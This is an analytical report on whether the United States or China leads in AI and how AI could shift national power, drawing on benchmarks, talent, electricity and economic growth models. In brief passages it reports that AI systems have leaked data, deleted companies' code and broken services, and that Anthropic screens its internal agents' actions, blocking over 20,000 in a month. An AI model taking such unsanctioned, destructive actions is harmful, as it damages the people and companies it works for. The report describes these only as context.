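| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | General ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | Open against frontier models | 4 |

### Why the tests disagree

Easy tests hide the gap between models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and Mythos scored 93%. On several sets of school competition mathematics, nearly every model scored above 95%, which left little room for a better model to score higher. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos 80%. On a test of exploit development, they scored 21% and 57%.

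PortBench is also private. Developers can tune models to a public test, and its questions may end up in training data. DeepSeek chose the tests behind its figures, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) examined the 35 results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat Fable 5, which was about five weeks old, on only 12.

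How much computing a model may use for each answer also matters. thezvi notes that Moonshot ran Kimi K3's tests at maximum effort and guesses that the model is about six months behind, and at least four. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded from the same release that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

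Stanford's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", in the words of Business Today (2026), with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of the score means very little. If the top score is around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, which implies that the American model would win at least 85% of votes.

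That is a real change in what people like. But a voter who asks for a birthday poem can't tell which of the two models is better at hacking a power company, which is what a defence ministry would care about.

Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI varied widely in 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a new low of about 3%. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Release dates explain part of this movement, since a lag measured in months grows daily until the country that is behind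 releases a better model.

### Models that the public never sees

All these comparisons rely on models that evaluators can test, and the leading American companies have stronger ones. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argues that release dates can understate that gap. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, did slightly better on one index than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the gap looked like less than two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and the comment puts the true gap at about six months. This estimate relies on a guess that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 soon after finishing it. Chinese companies may also have better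 models than they publish, although companies trying to win customers from stronger rivals have less reason to delay releasing them.

Even experts with access were confused about how Mythos compared with GPT-5.5 at hacking. Some early tests used an internal version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. Epoch AI found that people who saw no great difference between the two models had often been looking at results for the internal version.

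Hidden models can cause a rival to underestimate or overestimate the American lead. Chinese leaders who look only at public rankings might think they are nearly level and relax. If they know that better models exist but not how much better, they might instead imagine a larger lead than there is. Neither government can easily correct the mistake, since a company that demonstrates a secret model shows its competitors what is possible, and a claim without a demonstration is hard to believe. American leaders may not know much more about their own side's models if the companies don't tell them everything.

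An unreleased model can already provide economic or military power. A company that uses one to write its software is getting output from it, and a spy agency with access could treat it as a weapon. Only the uses that secrecy prevents, such as the work outside customers would do with it, are potential power.

### Will a lead of some months last?

In Copeland's terms, losing a lead of four to eight months would seem to be only a temporary oscillation. The leader could recover with its next model, and the follower has many ways to catch up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China's strength lies in dozens of capable developers that take turns at the front. Sanctions or bad luck that hit one of them would therefore not stop the rest.

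By most measures, however, the lead has not alternated between the two countries. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The AI Index did find that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, but that finding rests mostly on Arena votes. Luck is a poor explanation for a lead that lasted three years while individual models came and went. The United States probably has a lasting advantage in the inputs to models, including a much larger stock of compute, which would explain the lag.

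The opposite view is that even a small early lead could grow into a decisive one that nobody can close. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI2027*, which examine how rapid progress in AI could make this happen. The usual mechanism is that better models speed up the research that produces the next models.

Faster progress can widen the gap in ability between two countries even if the lag in time stays the same. Suppose that an ability doubles every six months and that China is six months behind the United States on the same path. The American model always has twice the ability of the Chinese one. If research speeds up in both countries until the ability doubles every two months, China is still six months behind, but the American model has eight times the ability. At one doubling a month, it has 64 times. This may be what thezvi means by "the months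 are denser now". For the lag itself to grow, the leader would need something the follower could not get, such as enough compute to run far more experiments, or methods that stayed secret.

There was little sign by the middle of 2026 that the lead was compounding. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. Epoch AI had put open-weight models three months and about 7 points behind in general ability in late 2025, and its later figure was four months and 8 points, a difference well within the error. If the lead were compounding, the follower should have been falling clearly further behind on both measures. Unreleased models are a reason for caution, because a lead that grew inside the companies would not appear in either measure until they published something.

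The military value of a seven-month lead also depends a good deal on how the leader uses it, because a temporary lead can bring lasting gains. The companies in Project Glasswing used their months with Mythos to repair flaws in their software, and those repairs will still be there when Chinese models are as good at hacking. A spy agency that used the same months to get into a rival's networks might keep its access for years, until somebody found it.

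If a Chinese company released the world's best model tomorrow, American leaders could reasonably treat it as an oscillation, since American companies could probably catch up within a few months. They would have more reason to worry if Chinese companies did this three or four times in a row with about a tenth of the world's compute. That would suggest that compute had always mattered less than American leaders thought, and buying more chips would not solve the problem.

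## Talent, electricity and the capacity to adopt AI

Trained people, spare electricity and the capacity to adopt new technology are the AI assets that best fit Copeland's idea of potential power, since a country can have plenty of all three and produce little with them. A country with a tenth of the world's compute could still build the best models if it had much better researchers. It could also gain more from ordinary models than its rival gained from the best ones if more of its companies used AI well.

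### Where AI researchers study and work

MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the best-known count of AI talent. It treated authors with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers, and recorded the countries of each author's first degree and present job.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
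|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

If few foreigners worked in China, the share of top researchers educated in China who worked there rose from about 38% in 2019 to about 60% in 2022. China still employed fewer top researchers than the United States. Among the top 2% in 2022, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China. Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who builds frontier models, because the leading American companies now publish little of their best work.

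Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, traced 100 of them from MacroPolo's 2019 group and found 87 still at American institutions. But far fewer new people are arriving. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before the latest count and about 11 in the latest.

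Slow record-keeping may explain part of such a steep drop, but American policy changed too. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the usual route for foreign engineers. China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers the following month.

Chinese companies also rely less than they used to on people with foreign training. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Some senior people have also returned to China. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. American companies still recruit many Chinese researchers, though. Seven of the first eleven people Meta hired that year for its superintelligence team were born in China.

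### People who can leave

AI researchers can change countries in a few weeks, whereas German leaders in 1914 could do nothing about the size of Russia's population. Suppose one country has 60 leading researchers and its rival has 40. If the rival trains ten more, which takes about a decade, the first country still leads 60 to 50. If ten researchers move from the first country to the rival instead, each has 50.

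A researcher who moves abroad arrives already trained, at another country's expense, and brings knowledge that isn't in any paper. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, is the famous case. American officials accused him of communist sympathies, kept him under partial house arrest for five years and in 1955 let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

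A country can therefore lose potential power quickly through emigration, but the resulting decline is rarely inevitable in Copeland's sense. The government can change its visa rules, and companies can pay more. The government can also stop people from leaving. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports, and a year later the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. But such measures also give Chinese students abroad a reason not to come home.

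### How much AI research AI already does

Counting researchers makes less sense if AI does a growing share of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D"), describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI R&D. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, which counts as "leading",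 the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

Anthropic calls these measurements a prototype. Claude was in effect grading itself, and no outsider had checked the result when Anthropic published it. Other companies don't use the same method, so nobody can compare the 26% with a figure for OpenAI or DeepSeek.

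A share of the work is also different from a share of the progress. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, makes a similar point about programming. If researchers spend half their time on things other than code, and every result needs both, even instant coding can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reason to doubt those assumptions is that faster coding may let researchers replace some careful thinking with many quick experiments.

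In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI describes using an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Agents here are models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves. The agents' success rate excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make it too high or too low.

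OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed up in November with a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they had learned to choose tasks that suit agents, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

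Neither company's figures directly measure whether models are improving faster. To find out, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

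That estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A foreign government trying to judge the American lead would also lack that evidence.

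### Which researchers still matter

AI has taken over much more of the engineering than of the decision-making. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes the two and counts coding, infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. At OpenAI, high-level planning was only a tiny part of agents' output, and people still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

That may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to pick a better next step than a human researcher at points in real projects where the researcher was struggling. Claude succeeded 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the experiment covered only those points, the figures don't mean that Claude had better judgement in general.

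OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. But the question was hypothetical, and people tend to overrate tools they rely on.

If agents can do a good part of a junior engineer's job, China's large supply of AI graduates is a smaller advantage than it looks, because the United States has far more compute to run agents on. The few hundred people who are good at choosing what to try would become more valuable, since each would direct much more work, but rival companies can hire them away quickly. A country's talent may therefore depend less on the size of its universities and more on whether a small group wants to live there, which would make it a less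 stable form of potential power than Copeland had in mind.

### Electricity

China has far more electricity than the United States, and it is adding more every year.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | about 4.4 trillion kWh | about 10.4 trillion kWh |
| Increase over 2024 | about 120 billion kWh | about 490 billion kWh |
| New generating capacity | 53 GW | about 540 GW |

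The American supply figure is generation and the Chinese one is consumption, which are close enough for this purpose. The capacity row exaggerates China's advantage, because most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce far less than their maximum over a year. The increase in supply is a better measure. It averages 56 gigawatts for China, which matches the combined capacity of all US data centres in the survey by Everlyn and colleagues, and about 14 gigawatts for the United States.

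China also has more spare generating capacity, which is a form of potential power. Its coal and gas plants run about half the time on average, and Goldman Sachs expects the country to have some 400 gigawatts to spare by 2030, more than three times what the bank expects all the world's data centres to need.

American grids have much less spare capacity. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target in its December 2025 auction for 2027–28 supply. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in autumn 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

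At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would use a little under 2 gigawatts, about 3% of one year's growth in China's power supply. At the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2, Nvidia's 2026 output would use about 19 gigawatts. If 72% of those chips went to the United States, in line with the American share of compute, they would use almost all of one year's growth in American power supply. Chips therefore limit China's AI expansion, while both chips and power limit expansion in the United States.

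In America, though, the problem is mostly how long it takes to get electricity. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies can afford to pay a lot for it, and several have put gas turbines next to their buildings instead of waiting for the grid. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand with existing plants if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, during the hours of highest demand. That would be enough for several years of growth at the 2026 rate, if local authorities and residents allowed the construction.

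China's electricity surplus helps it make do with less efficient chips, and the Financial Times reported in late 2025 that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. But cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips. The surplus would matter much more if Huawei made 15 million H100-equivalents a year, the optimistic case for 2030. Even at Horinger's efficiency, those would need about 31 gigawatts, which China now adds in seven months. An American official could reasonably worry about that, because once China solved its chip problem, nothing else would slow it down for long.

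### Ding's diffusion argument

A country could have the researchers, chips and electricity and still get little out of AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the decisive factor in past industrial revolutions was how well a country spread a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, through its whole economy. Many scholars had thought that countries rose by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades, and it depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure: the schools, training and professional standards that give ordinary firms enough people who can use the technology.

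Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led the chemical industry, the most advanced new industry of the age. Just before the First World War it made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, and ambitious American chemists went to German universities to study. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the leading economic power, so dominating such an industry did not decide which country would. The US share of world manufacturing output rose from about 15% in 1880 to 32% in 1913, while Germany's rose from under 9% to 15% and Britain's fell from 23% to 14%.

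Ding attributes much of this to machine tools, which cut metal to exact shapes. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg showed how they spread. During the Civil War, a Rhode Island company making muskets needed twist drills, and workers had to file the spiral grooves of each drill by hand. Joseph Brown, a local toolmaker, designed a milling machine that could cut the grooves. It could also cut gears and other awkward shapes, so makers of sewing machines bought it, followed by makers of bicycles and eventually cars. Each industry improved the tools and passed the improvements on.

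European engineers knew about American machine tools, and the British government bought some for its rifle factory in the 1850s. America's advantage was that it had more people who could install, run and repair them. Under an act of 1862, the states used federal land to pay for colleges that taught engineering to large numbers of students who would never become scientists. American engineers also agreed on standard screw threads, so a bolt from one workshop would fit a machine from another.

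The case is persuasive, but the United States also had many other advantages. It had about 97 million people by 1913, against Germany's 67 million, and it had vast deposits of coal, iron and oil and the world's largest market without internal tariffs. High wages gave American employers a strong reason to buy machines. It is hard to say how much of the American rise would have happened with Germany's colleges and screw standards.

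Ding explains economic power, but Copeland also has to consider military power. An industry too small to determine which country has the larger economy may still be very useful to an army. When war came, Germany's dye companies turned quickly to explosives and poison gas. Frontier models could be similar if they are best at hacking. But Pruet and colleagues support Ding's view over longer periods. They write that general-purpose technologies and slow economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. They cite the marine chronometer, which was designed for merchant ships and later let European navies reach places that had been safe from them.

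In 2025, Ding compared the race to build a sufficiently advanced AI system to a sprint, followed by a marathon of adoption. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that accidents reduce what countries gain from adoption. AI systems have already leaked data, deleted companies' code and broken online services, and a country that adopts AI quickly and carelessly has more of these accidents. A country that lost the sprint could therefore still gain more overall. For example, if one country gained 10 units a year from AI and lost 4 to accidents, and another started a year later but gained 9 and lost 1, their totals would be equal four years after the first country started, and the second would be ahead after five.

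### Adoption in the two countries

The history of electricity shows why adoption is slow. The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. Large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Pruet and colleagues suspect that organisations are at a similarly early stage with AI.

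In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the abilities themselves. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, and most office and ministry jobs include many open-ended tasks.

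Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. Anthropic (2025) cites survey data in which 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Yet only about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau at the start of 2026 that they used it. Both figures can be right, because a survey of firms counts a large employer only once, and employees often use chatbots without telling anyone.

Estimates for China differ even more. The country's official internet information centre counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or about 43% of the population. Microsoft, which estimates use mainly from its own data, put the share at about 16% of working-age people in China and 28% in the United States. China is well behind or well ahead of the United States, depending on which Chinese figure is right. Microsoft has little data on the use of Chinese apps, and the Chinese survey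 probably counts people who tried a chatbot only once or twice.

User counts are also a poor measure of how deeply a technology has changed work. China has an advantage in factories. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Most of those robots run fixed programs and need no AI, but a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers to maintain them is easier to improve with AI. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target for AI agents and devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027. Ding has argued that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so the target addresses the right problem, but officials may count whatever helps them reach 70%.

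### Could capable agents adopt themselves?

Unlike machine tools, an AI agent can help with its own adoption. It can learn a company's software from the documentation, connect systems that don't work together and explain the result to the staff. If agents supply the skills that adoption needs, the engineers and training colleges in Ding's account matter less, and a country could spread AI as fast as it could buy compute.

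OpenAI's own researchers offer some evidence for this. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but was using about $600 of AI a day by mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. By August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. Agents were also removing one obstacle to their own use, problems with internal systems. They became so good at fixing these problems that fewer people came to the sessions where experts used to help, and one team stopped holding them.

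An AI company is one of the easiest places to adopt AI, because the staff understand it, the work is mostly code, and the company makes the product. Even there, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed a person to step in. A hospital also has to deal with patient privacy, old equipment and liability for mistakes. An AI agent may be able to write a new hospital procedure, but a person still has to approve it before it can be used.

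Companies that adopt AI agents also have to supervise them. Soni reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August, screened every action before it happened, and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that is over 20,000 blocked actions. Few ordinary companies could build such a system. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, nearly a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only a fifth had a mature way of governing them.

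Agents will most likely speed up adoption much more where the main obstacle is a lack of skill than where it is law, a lack of trust or the interests of people who like things as they are. Both countries have plenty of these other obstacles. If skill turns out to be the main obstacle, the American lead in compute becomes more valuable, because compute would speed up adoption as well as research.

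### AI in power transition theory

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (August 2026) argues that it is better to ask how AI changes the sources of power a state already has than to treat AI as one more asset, as most writing on AI and the balance of power does. The paper builds on Organski's theory, whose followers trace national power to population, economic output and political capacity, meaning a government's ability to raise resources from its people and use them.

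One common version of that theory multiplies the three:

power = population × output per head × political capacity

The paper is conceptual and does not estimate the effects, but an example with invented numbers shows why the idea is useful. Suppose AI raises output per head by 10% in the United States and by 5% in China. Suppose it also helps China's government to collect taxes and direct industry, raising its political capacity by 10%, but leaves the US government's capacity unchanged. American power would then grow by 10% and China's by 15.5% (1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155), so China would gain ground even though its economy had benefited half as much.

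AI might also change the population term by making up for some of the decline in China's workforce. Because the terms multiply, the same percentage improvement in both countries leaves their ratio unchanged.

This reasoning also fits Copeland's concept of potential power, although the two theories disagree about whether the danger comes from a rising China or a declining United States.

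## How AI could change the conversion of one kind of power into another

Copeland's theory assumes that states turn people and resources into economic output, and output into arms, slowly enough for leaders to judge a rival's future strength from what it has today. AI might speed up this conversion. Machines could do work that now needs people, economies could grow fast enough to overtake one another within a year or two, and a rich state could build weapons that its rivals could not counter.

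Earlier inventions also changed what a country's assets were worth. *National Power After AI* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of railways, which benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel. But a state still has to put a new technology to use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, considers a scenario in which the United States or China builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that dominance would not follow automatically, because the country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives, and might sometimes find none.

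### AI workers in place of people

If a country can turn compute into labour, as Parrack argues, it may need fewer people. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state's influence has historically depended on its wealth and population, but that its power will come to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

An example with invented figures shows what this would mean. One state has 340 million people and five times the compute of its rival, which has 1,400 million people. Assume that AI workers are as useful as people and that their number is proportional to compute. If the rival runs *x* million of them, the two workforces are equal when:

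340 + 5*x* = 1,400 + *x*

This gives *x* = 265. The smaller state then runs 1,325 million AI workers, and each side has a total of 1,665 million. If both keep adding compute at the same ratio, the smaller state pulls ahead. With seven times the rival's compute, roughly the American lead over China, it would draw level when the rival had only 177 million AI workers. (These figures count children and pensioners. If half of each population works, the break-even points halve too.)

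It is very hard to say how close the real world is to this point. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) tried to count AI workers using tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output was equivalent to the thinking of some 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The two methods combined gave a middle estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

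OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, so the middle estimate is roughly 15 AI workers per chip. At that rate, China would need about 12 million H100-equivalents to run 177 million AI workers, but it will have only 4 to 5 million at the end of 2026. At the ends of the estimate's interval, China would need under 300,000 chips or over 200 million, so the break-even point could already be past or many years away. Each chip may also do more than it did in 2025, since Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year.

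All these counts apply only to tasks that AI can already do. The effect on the rest of the economy depends on whether AI replaces people or works alongside them. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models this with a number *ρ*, which is higher the more easily AI can replace labour and reaches 1 when the two are perfect substitutes. If ordinary capital earns a share *α* of income, AI makes workers more valuable when *ρ* is below 1 − *α* and takes work away from them when *ρ* is above it. If *α* is a third, the threshold is two-thirds.

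The example with 340 million people assumed that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people. Suppose instead that every AI worker needs one person to check its output and act on it. When the rival has 265 million AI workers, it can use them all, while the smaller state can use only 340 million of its 1,325 million. The smaller state is still ahead, but the rival overtakes it once it has more than 340 million AI workers, and can keep gaining until it has 1,400 million. More AI therefore favours the state with more compute if AI replaces people, but the state with more people if AI workers need people to work with them.

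Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, builds a measure closer to the second view. It multiplies a country's population by its level of skill and then by 1 + *AC*, where *A* stands for digital infrastructure and innovation and *C* for regulation and ethics, each scored from 0 to 1. AI readiness can therefore at most double a country's score, so 340 million people could never count as more than 680 million at equal skill. Shin chose that ceiling for clarity and did not estimate it. Across 144 countries, the measure tracked total output a little better than population and skill alone. Most of the movement in the rankings came from skill.

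Population is also changing, and forecasts of it have changed considerably. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models the world economy in 17 regions up to 2100, first with the United Nations population forecast of 2017 and then with that of 2024. In the 2024 forecast, China's population falls from 1,419 million to 639 million, while that of the United States grows from 345 million to 421 million.

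| Assumptions | US share of world output in 2100 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 population forecast, automation at its recent pace | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| 2024 population forecast, automation at its recent pace | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 population forecast, transformative AI | 25.3% | 16.9% |

Transformative AI raised America's share by nearly 11 percentage points, about as much as seven years of disappointing data on Chinese births lowered China's. Transformative AI here means that the share of American income going to capital rises from 34% in 2017 to 60% in 2050. In the model, investment flows to the countries where new technology earns the highest return, and countries with cheap labour and expensive capital delay adopting it.

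In the model, China is one of the countries that delay automation, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Chinese companies install nearly nine times as many industrial robots a year as American ones. Benzell and colleagues also calibrate the model so that the United States keeps a technological edge over China for the whole century. Without that edge, much of the American gain might disappear. Population size still matters a great deal in the model. At the recent pace of automation, a United States that admitted no more immigrants would have 9.2% of world output in 2100 instead of 14.4%.

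In comparing the two countries, Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues point out in *Population, Power, and Security* that population also supplies soldiers. An AI system can plan ammunition deliveries or fly a drone, but an army that captures a town still needs people to hold it.

### How fast could one economy overtake another?

Suppose a state with an economy of 80 is catching up with one at 100. If their yearly growth rates are *g* and *h*, the time until they are level is:

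years = ln(100 ÷ 80) ÷ ln[(1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*)]

| Growth of the state at 80 | Growth of the state at 100 | Years until they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 11.6 |
| 10% | 3% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 3% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 28% | 14.4 |

A government can reform an education system or build a fleet in twelve years, but most take more than one year just to pass a budget and spend it. In the commitment-problem model, sudden shifts like the one-year case tempt a declining state to fight. But the last row shows that fast growth alone doesn't produce a sudden shift. If AI speeds up both economies by similar amounts, the follower takes as long as before to catch up, so the effect depends on whether one state gets the boost well before the other.

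In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that robots could automate all labour and push growth into the tens of percent a year. If so, he expects the leaders' GDP to "trounce" that of the countries behind within a decade. Two economies that start equal and grow at 30% and 3% a year would differ about tenfold after ten years.

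Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) works through the idea more cautiously. Today more output doesn't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and good robots it would, because a country could spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought, a research organisation, represents this with the equation:

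*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so if two economies have the same *k*, the larger always grows faster. If an economy of 100 starts at 3% growth, one of 80 starts at 2.4%. After 20 years their outputs are 250 and 154, and after 30 years they are 1,000 and 286. The smaller economy has fallen from 80% of the larger to 29%, even though *k* is the same for both. A little after year 33, the equation gives infinite output for the larger economy, so it can't hold for that long.

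This picture treats each country in isolation. If countries trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks AI could take it past half. A rise like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would bring its share to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

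No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, for example, it would have to do without the Dutch machines that print advanced circuits until American companies learned to make them. Forethought replies that even if output temporarily fell to a third of its previous level in every country, a country with more than half of world output would still be ahead when growth resumed.

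Copying, which helped Japan and then China grow so quickly, is a harder problem for the leading country. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A German manufacturer, for example, would use American models to learn how to build better robots, and would build them in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from a group of American allies that extends today's chip controls to leave authoritarian countries behind.

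A lead of this kind could also become permanent. A country that used a temporary advantage to claim resources in space might keep control of them after others had caught up in technology. Those resources include most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. RAND has built a model of two competing economies to study a nearer-term version of the problem, in which gaps in technology, in its use and in hardware reinforce one another until a temporary lead limits what the rival can do.

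Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. In Copeland's view, this is a large omission, because countries that foresaw becoming economically irrelevant would have a motive to act while still strong.

### Weak links

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, and the main reason is bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which every task is essential, so that output depends on whichever ones are scarcest. They first consider an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by:

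[1 ÷ (1 − *s*)]^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.3, which means not very easily. Thinking work that can be done at a computer accounts for roughly a third of GDP. With *σ* at 0.3, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, because the rest of the economy, from nursing to rewiring old buildings, would limit the gain.

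A lot depends on that 0.3. At 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple.

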